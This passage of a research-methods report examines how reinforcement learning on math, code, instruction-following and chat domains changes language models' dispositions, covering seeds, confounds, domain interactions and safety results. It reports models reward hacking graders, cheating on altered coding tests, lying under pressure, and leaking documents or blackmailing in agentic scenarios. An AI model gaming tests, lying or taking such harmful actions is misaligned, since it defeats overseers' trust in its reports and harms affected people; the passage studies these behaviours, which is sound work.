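# Controlled experiments on how reinforcement learning domains change the dispositions of language models

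## How language models are trained and what is meant by a disposition

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers turn it into an assistant in several stages. One of the last is usually reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Most of the tasks involve math, programming or software tools, and developers choose them to make the model more capable. The same training can also change how the model tends to behave, such as how often it lies under pressure or cheats on a test it cannot pass honestly. To find out which part of training causes such a change, researchers train copies of one model in ways that differ in a single respect, such as the kind of task, and compare how the copies behave.

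### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and takes up most of the computing time. At every position in a huge body of text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives the training objective as minimising the sum of −log *p* over all positions, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. This objective has no term for honesty or helpfulness, so any tendencies the model has at this point come from the text.

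What follows varies between developers, and few of them publish it in full. An exception is the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data and the intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the model) for each stage of a family of models. The smaller of their two reasoning models, with 7 billion parameters, went through these:

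| Stage | What the model trains on | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, scientific papers, code and other text | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | Selected math, code, question-answering and reasoning text | 100 billion tokens |
| Long-context extension | Long documents | 50 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with responses to imitate | About 2.3 million examples |
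| Preference tuning | Pairs of a better and a worse response | 200,000 pairs |
| RL | Prompts with a grader | About 105,000 prompts |

Midtraining is the vaguest of these terms. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that it has no standard definition and uses it to mean any intermediate phase between pretraining and the later, much smaller stages. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) says its purpose is to strengthen particular abilities, such as mathematics and coding, without losing general competence. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning in this stage. A "base" model, which nominally has had no training as an assistant, may therefore already have seen a good deal of text in which an assistant answers a user.

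In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate given responses. For Olmo 3, many of these responses came from other companies' reasoning models, and about 4% of the examples used prompts from safety datasets. Preference tuning then raises the probability of the better response in each pair relative to the worse one. Developers have mostly used it to bring models closer to human preferences, but Ettinger and colleagues used it largely to improve reasoning, by pairing the output of a 32-billion-parameter model with that of a 0.6-billion-parameter one. A stage's name is therefore a poor guide to how it changes a model's behaviour.

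Some developers add character training, which teaches a model to follow a written list of principles, often called a constitution. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) did this on a small scale in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, using gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They first trained it on 25 million tokens of generated documents that portray the model as already following the constitution, a method called synthetic document fine-tuning. They then used SFT on about 5,000 question-and-answer pairs, followed by 60 steps of RL in which another language model judged each answer against the constitution.

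This report mainly concerns capability RL, which aims to improve task performance and usually relies on automatic checks. Olmo 3's RL prompts come from four domains, each with its own grader. For math, a program compares the final answer with a reference answer. For code, another runs the response against a set of tests. For instruction following, a program checks whether the response obeys the constraints stated in the prompt. For general chat, a language model gives the response a score between 0 and 1. An environment is a task together with its tools, rules and grader.

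The order of training stages also varies. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes two models built on the same base. R1-Zero went straight to RL, without SFT. R1 had a little SFT on conversational examples, then RL on reasoning, then more SFT, then a second round of RL that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

### One update of reinforcement learning

The usual algorithm in the experiments on dispositions is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), or some variant of it. R1-Zero's training shows how it works. At each step the current model receives 32 questions and writes 16 answers to each. A rule-based grader scores every answer for correctness and for following the required format. The algorithm then compares each score with the other scores for the same question:

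$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the score of answer *i*, *G* is the number of answers to the question (16 in this case), std is the standard deviation of their scores, and *A<sub>i</sub>* is the answer's advantage. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The mean is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the tokens of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely, and a clipping rule limits how much one update can change any token's probability. The updated model then answers new questions. Over 10,400 such steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

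Because answers are compared within their group, the model learns nothing from a question whose answers all get the same score. Ettinger and colleagues discard such groups. They also leave out the division by the standard deviation, which inflates the weight of questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right. The division would raise the advantage of a single right answer among 16 from 0.94 to nearly 4.

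Many versions of GRPO include a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model. DeepSeek used a small coefficient of 0.001 for this penalty and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the penalty so that training could change the model more freely.

An answer's advantage applies to all of its tokens and depends only on the score. If one program solves a coding problem and another just recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, both pass, and the update reinforces both equally. Reward hacking is earning a high score through a flaw in the grader or environment instead of doing the intended task. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen that they were susceptible to reward hacking. In R1's second round of RL, it used preference-based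 rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because using them for more steps could lead to reward hacking. Whether a model that learns such tricks in training becomes more inclined to cheat elsewhere is a separate question about its dispositions.

### Dispositions and capabilities

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, such as lying under pressure or refusing harmful requests. It differs from a capability, which is something a model is able to do. For example, a model may be able to write a convincing lie but rarely do so.

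Researchers often prefer the word "propensity", which *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) recommends as less loaded than "alignment". In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) distinguish propensity from capability mathematically. In their formulation, more capability never lowers the chance of success on a task, whereas a propensity has an ideal range for each task, and too much or too little of it lowers the chance of success. Their simplest example is a model that likes red and must choose the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, a slight preference for red is enough to cause a mistake, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference is. In both cases the model is able to compare the two numbers. When Romero-Alvarado and colleagues shifted the propensities of six families of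 models in either direction, propensities and capabilities together predicted performance better than either did alone.

Researchers usually measure a disposition crudely, by writing situations that invite the behaviour and reporting how often it occurs. Capability RL makes these rates hard to interpret because it is meant to change what a model can do, and most tests of dispositions depend partly on capability.

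MASK, which Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) introduced in *The MASK Benchmark* to test lying under pressure, takes the most care over this. The researchers ask a model about a fact several times in neutral terms to establish what it "believes", then give it a task with a reason to say otherwise, such as writing a press statement. A statement counts as a lie if it contradicts the neutral answers, whether or not those were true. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 27% of the examples and Grok 2 on 63%. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but, if anything, less honest (−0.60). Evasive answers do not count as lies, so a model that merely becomes more evasive will look more honest in a comparison before and after training.

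StrongREJECT measures compliance with harmful requests. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) presents 313 requests that models ought to refuse and a grader that gives refusals 0 and scores other answers on how specific and convincing they are. The score therefore reflects both willingness and ability, so a model that refuses as often as before could score higher after RL only because its answers have improved.

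Two tests of cheating recur. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests of existing coding problems so that they contradict the written task. A model can pass only by violating the instructions, so its pass rate is its cheating rate. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, cheated on 76% of one set of realistic software tasks but on only 2.9% of a set of short programming problems altered in the same way. The wording of the prompt mattered even more. On another set, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under one that told it to stop and report flawed tests. The second test, School of Reward Hacks, is simpler because the prompt includes an exploitable method for grading the answer. In an example from Khursheed and colleagues, the task is to write a thank-you note, and the grade is based on the number of phrases like "grateful".

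These two tests can give different results. Khursheed and colleagues found that their character-trained models cheated less than the original gpt-oss-20b on School of Reward Hacks, but about as often on the software tasks of ImpossibleBench. A shift on one test is decent evidence about behaviour on similar tasks, but one would want to see it on both tests before calling it a changed disposition to cheat.

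The agentic misalignment scenarios make a model an agent with tools inside a company and test whether it takes harmful actions, such as leaking documents or blackmailing someone. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), an unmodified Llama 3.3 70B leaked documents in 4.6% of runs. Fine-tuning on adversarial examples of tool use raised the rate to about 24%, and fine-tuning on benign examples raised it to 15.5%. Without the benign comparison, the whole increase would have seemed to come from the adversarial content.

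*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that compares each fine-tuned model with its starting model and nearly always with a control copy trained on the same prompts with harmless answers. It also tracks capability and coherence, and scores eight behaviours separately, including deception and sycophancy. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misaligned answers had quite different profiles across these behaviours, so a model's behaviour may have changed even if its overall rate has not.

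### Why comparing released models is not enough

Suppose a company's new model lies more often on MASK than its predecessor did. The new model may have different pretraining text, different responses to imitate, new RL environments and a longer RL run. Comparing the two models shows only the combined effect of these changes, not which of them is responsible.

The effects of different training stages can also offset each other. When Khursheed and colleagues ran MASK after each stage of character training, lying fell after the synthetic documents and SFT, then returned close to its original rate after RL. Someone who compared only the first and last models would conclude that training had barely changed honesty. The rebound is odd because honesty was one of the rules the judge rewarded in that RL stage. But the stage mixed questions about the constitution with math, code and chat prompts, so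 even testing after each stage doesn't show which of these brought the lying back.

The effect of RL can also depend on the training that came before it. Ettinger and colleagues ran RL on their 7-billion-parameter model from two starting points. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, RL directly after SFT lowered the score from 45.8 to 42.7, while RL after preference tuning raised it from 48.6 to 50.2. These are single runs and some of the difference may be noise, but they are a reason to specify the earlier training when describing the effect of RL.

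Occasionally two released models differ in only one way. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B came from continuing the RL run of Olmo 3 Think 32B from 750 steps to 2,300, so comparing the two shows the effect of more RL. The comparison cannot show the effect of any one domain, because the training mix included all four domains throughout. Isolating a domain's effect requires training separate copies of the same starting model on different domains. Ettinger and colleagues did this with their 7-billion-parameter base model, using separate runs for math, code, instruction following and a general mix. They were studying how pretraining data affects RL performance, not dispositions. The grader also changes when the domain changes from math to code, which complicates comparisons of dispositions as well as performance.

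## What it means to say that a training domain caused a disposition

Suppose a model lies more often after RL on agentic tasks, in which it uses tools over many steps. Saying that these tasks caused the lying means that the same model would have lied less if its training had left them out. Researchers can test this more directly than doctors can test a drug, because copies of a model, unlike patients, start out identical.

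Let *Y*(*S*) be the rate of lying after a copy trains on the set of domains *S*. The effect of adding a domain *D* to that set is

$$\Delta_D(S) = \mathbb{E}[Y(S \cup \{D\})] - \mathbb{E}[Y(S)]$$

The 𝔼 is an average over repeated training runs, since chance affects how any one run turns out. Everything except *D* must be the same on both sides. The effect also depends on *S*, so a domain may have a different effect alone than in a mix.

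Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that research on human-like misbehaviour in AI, such as deception, often claims more than its evidence supports. They distinguish evidence that a behaviour occurs, evidence that it has harmful consequences, and evidence of why it occurs. A claim that some part of training caused the behaviour needs evidence of why it occurs, which they say requires interventions and tests of alternative explanations.

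### What has to stay the same

A comparison of domains should hold fixed the algorithm, the KL penalty, the grader's quality, the amount of training, the order of training stages and the prompt format. Any of these might change a model's behaviour by itself, and several tend to change along with the domain.

In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) ran RL on copies of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, using math, code and logic puzzles. The math runs allowed answers of up to 8,192 tokens, sampled 8 answers per question and went through the data 12 times. The code runs allowed 4,096 tokens, sampled 5 answers and went through the data 15 times. These differences are reasonable if the aim is good performance, since math problems need longer reasoning. But if the math copy had lied more than the code copy, the longer answers could have been the reason. Even "the same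 amount of training" is ambiguous, because runs with equal numbers of updates can differ in the number of tokens.

Grader quality is harder to equalise. If a model can easily fool the tests for coding problems but not the answer checker for math, then the difference between code and math is partly a difference between a weak grader and a strong one. Ideally, both graders would reward wrong solutions equally often. Where that is impossible, the experiment can only support a claim about the domain and its grader together.

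Prompt format can greatly affect a model's test results. Li and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned copy on puzzles using one prompt template. On MATH500, a set of math problems, it scored 73.2% with that template but 1.8% with the standard template for Qwen models. Similarly, in an honesty test that used an unfamiliar template, the model from one arm might look evasive only because it could not handle the format.

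Earlier stages of training can reverse an effect, as with Olmo 3's GPQA scores. Li and colleagues ran the same RL on code, starting from the base model and from the instruction-tuned one. The base model's MATH500 score fell from 56.4% to 50.8%, while the instruction-tuned model's rose from 69.0% to 72.0%. Effects can also differ between model families. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave random rewards to two models during RL on math. Qwen2.5-7B improved on MATH500 from 40.8% to 57.5%, whereas Meta's Llama 3.1 8B fell from 32.5% to 26.8%. An effect found with one starting model is therefore only weak evidence of how another would respond.

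The measurement also has to stay the same. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers with different judge models and thresholds, the rate of misalignment ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Many reported effects are smaller than that difference.

### Adding, removing or replacing a domain

"What do agentic tasks do to honesty?" could mean three different things, and each calls for a different pair of arms.

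One could compare a model that has had no RL with a copy that has had RL on agentic tasks alone. The difference between them would include both the effects specific to agentic tasks and any effects RL would have had regardless of the tasks. Even harmless training can have side effects. For example, training on the benign examples of tool use made Llama 3.3 70B leak more documents.

One could instead remove agentic tasks from the full mix. This is closer to the decision a developer faces, but it makes the training run shorter. If the full mix takes 1,000 updates and 300 of them are agentic, the run without agentic tasks stops at 700, and a fall in lying might come from less RL overall rather than from the missing agentic tasks.

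The third option is to replace the agentic tasks with something else and keep the total amount of training constant. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) used this method, replacing 5% of an RL mix with conversations in which beneficial behaviour was rewarded. Replacement removes the difference in training length, but the result then depends on the substitute. If the substitute is math problems and they make the model more honest, the agentic tasks will look worse than they are. No substitute is neutral, so a study should name the one it used and preferably try more than one.

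### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Four copies of one model go through different RL, and each then takes the same test of lying under pressure:

| RL domains | Rate of lying |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Math | 12% |
| Agentic tasks | 20% |
| Math and agentic tasks | 30% |

Adding agentic tasks alone raises the rate of lying from 10% to 20%, a 10-point increase. Removing them from the full mix lowers it from 30% to 12%, an 18-point decrease. If the two single-domain runs are equally long, replacing agentic tasks with math lowers it from 20% to 12%, an 8-point decrease. All three figures are correct, but a headline that agentic RL "adds 10 points of lying" would mislead a developer who was thinking of dropping those tasks from the mix, because dropping them would lower the rate by 18 points.

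The figures differ because the domains interact. Separately, math adds 2 points and agentic tasks add 10, so without an interaction the last copy would lie 22% of the time. It lies 30% of the time, and the other 8 points appear only when the model trains on both domains. No fact determines which domain those 8 points belong to, but one can choose a rule for dividing them. The usual rule, which game theorists call the Shapley value, averages each domain's contribution over the orders in which the domains could enter the calculation. Agentic tasks add 10 points if they enter first and 18 if they enter after math, an average of 14. Math adds 2 points if it enters first and 10 if it enters second, an average of 6. The two averages sum to 20, the whole rise from 10% to 30%. The order refers only to the calculation, since the last copy trained on both domains together.

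Whether there is an interaction can depend on the scale. If the last copy had lied 24% of the time, that would be 2 points more than the 22% expected from adding the two effects, so there would be an interaction in points. There would be none in ratios, because math multiplies the 10% base rate by 1.2 and agentic tasks double it, which gives 24%. A rate of 30% is an interaction on either scale because it is higher than both 22% and 24%.

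Real interactions can be larger than this, at least for capabilities. Li and colleagues measured the base model's average score on two coding tests after RL on other domains. Math alone lowered the score by 3.2 points and puzzles alone raised it by 3.9. Adding these effects predicts a gain of 0.7 points, but training on both lowered the score by 22.6. Some of this drop may come from the training settings, because every run that included math used the longer math configuration and the puzzle-only run did not. Li and colleagues also report only one score for each mix. Even so, testing each domain separately would have given a very poor prediction of the combined result.

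One remedy is to train a model on every combination of domains, but the number of arms doubles with each added domain. Two domains need four arms, and the four domains in Olmo 3's mix need sixteen.

### Why the training run is the unit of replication

A random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the order of the problems and which answers the model samples. Small chance differences can grow during RL because the model trains on its own answers, so a lucky discovery early on changes what it tries later. Two runs that differ only in their seed can therefore end up with different rates of lying.

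Asking more test questions doesn't help with this. Suppose a researcher trains *n* copies per arm, gives each of them *m* questions, and finds that they lie at a rate of about *p*. If σ is the standard deviation between seeds, the variance of the difference between the two arms is roughly

$$\frac{2}{n}\left(\sigma^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{m}\right)$$

With a σ of 5 points, 1,000 questions and a lying rate of 20%, the first term in the brackets is 25 and the second is 1.6 (in squared percentage points). Asking 100,000 questions instead would cut the second term to 0.016 but wouldn't change the first. The researcher would know very precisely how often these particular copies lie, but not much more about what the domain tends to do.

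Researchers encountered this problem in RL before RL was applied to language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes an experiment in which a simulated running robot was trained ten times with the same algorithm and settings, and the runs were then split into two groups of five. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.0016. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there is no real effect. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) gives a similar example, in which comparing two equally good algorithms with five seeds each produced a p-value of 0.031.

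How many seeds are enough depends on the size of the effect. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about RL for language models on small budgets, uses the standard formula:

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of seeds per arm and Δ is the true difference. The constants *z<sub>α</sub>* = 1.96 and *z<sub>β</sub>* = 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Verma found a spread of about 5 points between seeds. At that spread, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 16 seeds per arm, a 3-point difference 44 and a 2-point difference nearly 100. Verma says a single run may be enough to measure a model's speed, for example, but not to show that training improved its accuracy by 2 points.

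Most studies use far fewer seeds. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which concerns RL on code, uses three per arm, as does *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), in which AI agents try to improve a small language model. *SD-Search* (2026), on training models to use a search engine, uses five. With a spread of 5 points, a study with three seeds per arm can reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more, and a study with five can detect differences of about 9 or more. The true thresholds are somewhat higher, because the formula underestimates them for such small samples.

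These counts are easier to defend when the spread is smaller, and sometimes it is much smaller. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, the standard deviation of coding accuracy was at most 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7-billion-parameter one. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, it was mostly between 1 and 3 points but reached 6.9 on code. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports about 4.4 points for a fine-tuned 35-billion-parameter model, which is larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe in that study.

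These are mostly measures of accuracy, and dispositions may well vary more. *Correctness vs Efficiency* gives a hint of this. Accuracy hardly differed between the 32-billion-parameter runs, but the rate at which their programs failed by exceeding resource limits had standard deviations of 1.3 and 3.3 points in two of the conditions. A study of dispositions should measure its own spread instead of using one from a math benchmark.

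Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, come closer to good practice than most. They used RL to teach Llama 3.3 70B to cheat on coding problems. In some runs, they first trained it on synthetic documents that portrayed such cheating as acceptable. The five runs without the documents had misalignment scores between 0.25 and 0.36, and the four runs with them had scores between 0.37 and 0.55. The error bars in their main figure pool the test samples from all runs and so understate the uncertainty, but their key test treats each run as one observation. There are 126 ways to split nine runs into groups of five and four, and the actual split is the most extreme, which gives a p-value of 1/126, or 0.008. With three runs per arm there are only 20 splits, so even a perfect separation would give a p-value of 0.05. Nine runs were enough to detect an effect this large, but they would probably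 have missed a 5-point effect because scores varied so much between runs.

At the other extreme, Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned each of 8 models once on each of 13 datasets. They acknowledge that their confidence intervals leave out variation between training runs. Each harmful fine-tune shared its seed with its harmless control. They conclude that this rules out training randomness as an explanation for the difference, but that is too strong, because the difference might have been larger or smaller under another seed. A shared seed helps even less in RL, since the two copies soon generate different answers and learn from different data.

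Too few test samples can also be a problem. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) bases the rates at which agents break rules on 48 attempts per context. For a rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, not counting differences between training runs.

When an experiment runs all four combinations of two domains, every run helps estimate the effects of both. Comparing two arms with 16 seeds each takes 32 runs and can detect a 5-point effect of one domain. The same 32 runs, divided among the four arms of the invented example, can detect 5-point average effects of both domains. Interactions take more runs to detect. The 8-point interaction in the example would take about 13 seeds per arm, or 52 runs, and a 5-point interaction would take about 32 seeds per arm, or 128 runs.

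### Testing many behaviours at once

Studies of dispositions usually report many outcomes, since nobody knows in advance which behaviour will change. If a domain has no effect and a researcher runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which Colas and colleagues recommend. It divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 tests a result needs a p-value below 0.0025. This makes even one false positive unlikely, but it misses many real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false positives among the results that a study declares significant. It ranks the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, compares the *k*th with 0.05 × *k*/*m*, and accepts every result up to the last one whose p-value is below its threshold. For example, if five tests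 gave p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.30, four would be below 0.05. The Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds would be 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure would accept the first three results, while Bonferroni would accept only the first.

Jagadeesh and colleagues used this procedure on 53 evaluations, of which 44 improved, 30 of them significantly. But their error bars measure variation across test samples, not across repeated training runs, and the correction can't account for that missing variation. All 53 evaluations compare the same two models, so one lucky training run could improve many of the results together.

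No correction helps if researchers choose the outcome after seeing the results. When Li and colleagues trained the base model on one set of math problems, its score rose from 70% to 82% on the coding test HumanEval but fell from 65% to 39% on MBPP, another coding test. Either test alone would support a confident claim about how math training affects coding, but the two claims would contradict each other. The best protection is to name the main outcome before training starts and treat other outcomes as exploratory.

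### Direct and indirect effects

Training on a domain can raise the measured rate of lying without making the model more inclined to lie. Agentic training might lead to longer answers, which give a judge more statements in which to find a falsehood. It might also make the model more skilful, so that it succeeds at deceptions it would previously have failed at. These indirect effects are still caused by the domain, and a company deciding whether to release the model should care about the total effect. But a claim that training changed the model's disposition refers only to the difference that remains when answer length and skill are held equal.

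Researchers can isolate the direct effect by setting the intermediate factor themselves. In the invented example, suppose they limit every answer to 100 words, and the copy without RL then lies 9% of the time and the agentic copy 12% of the time. The direct effect at that length is 3 percentage points, compared with a total effect of 10 without the limit.

Comparing only answers that happen to be equally long is easier but can mislead, because training affects which answers end up in the comparison. A model that writes briefly only on easy questions, for example, would contribute mainly easy questions. The same caution applies when Jagadeesh and colleagues look only at prompts that neither of their models refused. The improvement persists on those prompts, which is decent evidence that refusals don't explain all of it, but the prompts may not be typical.

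Skill is harder to hold constant than length. Researchers can compare checkpoints with the same task score, but the arms will then usually have had different amounts of training. Domingues and colleagues take the more modest step of flagging any model that becomes more misaligned while losing over 5 points on capability tests. Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 points and showed the largest rise in misalignment of their eight models, so some of that rise may reflect lost competence. Gemma-3-4B lost 5.9 points, nearly as much, but its misalignment rose less than half as much.

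## Adding or removing math and code problems

Math and code problems contain almost nothing about harmful requests or lying, so if RL on them changes how a model handles either, that is a side effect. The evidence so far covers compliance with harmful requests fairly well, willingness to admit ignorance less well, and honesty hardly at all.

### Compliance with harmful requests

In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) compared six RL-trained Qwen2.5 models with their starting models. Five had trained on math and one, CodeR1, on code. They trained three of the math models themselves and took the other three models from other teams. For their own training data, Cho and colleagues name GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, in the main text but list the harder MATH set in the appendix.

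They tested each model on 1,418 harmful prompts from five sets: 1,000 varied requests from the BeaverTails collection, 178 requests for hate speech, 100 prompts about physical safety, 100 harmful questions and 40 prompts on polarising topics. One grading model scored each answer's harmfulness from 0 to 4, and another classified the answer as harmful or not. On average, RL lowered the share of harmful answers by 3.2 percentage points (95% interval 2.3 to 4.1) and barely changed the harmfulness score. In two models with supervised training on reasoning, the share of harmful answers rose by about 25 percentage points.

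The RL average combines very different results. Weighting each model's results by the number of prompts in each set gives these changes:

| Starting model | RL | Harmful answers (points) | Harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Math, GRPO | +2.6 | −0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Math, GRPO | −8.8 | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Math, REINFORCE++ | −20.4 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Math, GRPO | +2.3 | +0.09 |
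| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Code, GRPO | +0.6 | −0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Math, GRPO | +4.0 | +0.19 |

The whole fall comes from the two runs that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a specialised model that gave harmful answers to about 60% of the prompts before RL. In the other four runs, the share of harmful answers rose by an average of 2.4 points. The significance test was only for an increase in harm across all the runs together, so large falls in two of them could hide increases in the others. The 32-billion-parameter model's share of harmful answers to BeaverTails prompts rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, with standard errors of about 1 point. That rise is too large to be sampling noise, although another training run might have given a different result.

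The instruction-tuned models also learned little math. The 7B model's MATH500 score went from 77.2% to 76.2%, and the 32B model's from 81.6% to 82.2%. Because the training barely changed the skill it targeted, these runs are a weak test of its side effects. The two GRPO runs that started from base models gained 14 and 17 points on MATH500, but those models presumably had fewer trained refusals to lose.

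Cho and colleagues compare pairs of these models to study the effects of task, algorithm and model size, and they call all the differences slight or negligible. However, the models in each pair also differ in other ways. To study task, they compare their own 7B math model with CodeR1, which has the same starting model but was trained by another team with its own data and settings. To study algorithm, they compare their own REINFORCE++ run with another team's GRPO run. The harmfulness scores changed similarly in these two runs, but the share of harmful answers fell by 20.4 points in one and 8.8 in the other, which is not a negligible difference. To study model size, they compare 7B and 32B runs that had different KL coefficients.

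### A theoretical case for no change

Cho and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that this kind of RL should preserve safety. They treat a model as first choosing a "path" *r* for its response to a prompt *x*, and assume that each path has a fixed probability of success, *g<sub>x</sub>*(*r*), and of being safe, *s<sub>x</sub>*(*r*). If training finds the best possible trade-off between reward and a KL penalty with coefficient β, the new probability of each path is its old probability multiplied by a weight *w<sub>x</sub>*(*r*) = exp(*g<sub>x</sub>*(*r*)/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The change in the safety rate is then

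$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[s_x] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[s_x] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{old}}(s_x, w_x)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w_x]}$$

Training changes safety only to the extent that successful responses were already more or less safe than unsuccessful ones. Suppose half of a model's responses to a prompt succeed, and 80% of the successful responses and all of the unsuccessful ones are safe. The safety rate starts at 90% and falls towards 80% as training removes the unsuccessful responses. If success and safety are independent, their covariance is zero and the safety rate does not change.

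Cho and colleagues assume independence but do not measure it. A more serious limitation is that the derivation optimises the response to each prompt separately. In practice, the model trains on math problems and then faces harmful requests absent from its training data. Whether it still refuses them depends on how training on one kind of prompt changes responses to another through the shared weights, which the derivation leaves out.

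They also derive a worst-case limit that does not assume independence. The safety rate can change by at most √χ², where χ² measures how far the new path probabilities are from the old. This limit is very loose at the KL coefficient they used for 7B models, 0.0001. With a penalty this weak, the optimum puts practically all probability on successful paths, and χ² is about 1/*q* − 1, where *q* is the success rate before training. If the model already gets a prompt right 90% of the time, the limit allows the safety rate to change by up to 33 points. At a success rate of 50% or less, it allows any change.

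### The Olmo 3 branches

The copies of Olmo 3's 7B base model that Ettinger and colleagues trained on single domains, or on a mix of them, allow a better comparison. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested these copies on harmful requests from two benchmarks, 436 from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each final answer gave substantive harmful help. On SORRY-Bench they also used the benchmark's own judge, which has a different threshold. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers:

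| RL domain | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate | SORRY-Bench, own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.0 | 35.4 | 55.4 |
| Math | 35.1 | 39.2 | 44.1 |
| Code | 25.7 | 32.8 | 47.3 |
| Instruction following | 10.3 | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| General chat | 55.7 | 59.3 | 89.0 |
| Mix of all four | 20.2 | 25.8 | 37.2 |

Math had little consistent effect, with scores falling slightly on one benchmark and rising slightly on the other. Code looks safer than math under Claude's judgments but slightly less safe under SORRY-Bench's own judge. The large effects come from the other two domains, which are 45 points apart on both benchmarks. The mix is about 11 points safer than the average of the four single-domain copies, another sign that domains interact.

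Latif and colleagues do not interpret these differences as causal because the copies had different training data and objectives. Ettinger and colleagues also wrote a separate prompt template for each domain. Latif and colleagues gave the base model a plain completion prompt but used chat templates for later checkpoints, and they cut off these copies' answers at 4,096 tokens, although training had allowed 16,000. Scores also varied between runs with the same settings, with one Olmo checkpoint scoring 3.0% on SORRY-Bench in one run and 3.9% in another.

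Their caution is clearly right for the comparison between math and code, where the ranking depends on the judge. A 45-point gap between copies of one base model trained with the same algorithm is harder to dismiss. A plausible reason for the general-chat result is that its language-model grader may reward doing whatever the user asks. The instruction-following result could partly reflect worse answers, since a muddled answer to a harmful request counts as safe. When Ettinger and colleagues trained another Olmo model on instruction following alone, its score on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, fell as its instruction following improved.

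These copies had no safety training before RL. RL had a smaller effect on safety in the full Olmo 3 pipeline, where it comes last. RL lowered the reasoning model's unsafe rate from 12.2% to 7.6% on SORRY-Bench and from 18.2% to 15.3% on AILuminate. For the non-reasoning model, the rate fell from 5.3% to 3.9% on SORRY-Bench and rose from 8.9% to 9.8% on AILuminate. Preference tuning had raised the rate in all four cases. Ettinger and colleagues' own safety score for the 32B non-reasoning model followed a similar pattern, falling from 92.1 to 88.9 with preference tuning and then rising slightly to 89.5 with RL. Because the RL mix included chat, these results don't isolate the effect of math or code.

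### Admitting ignorance

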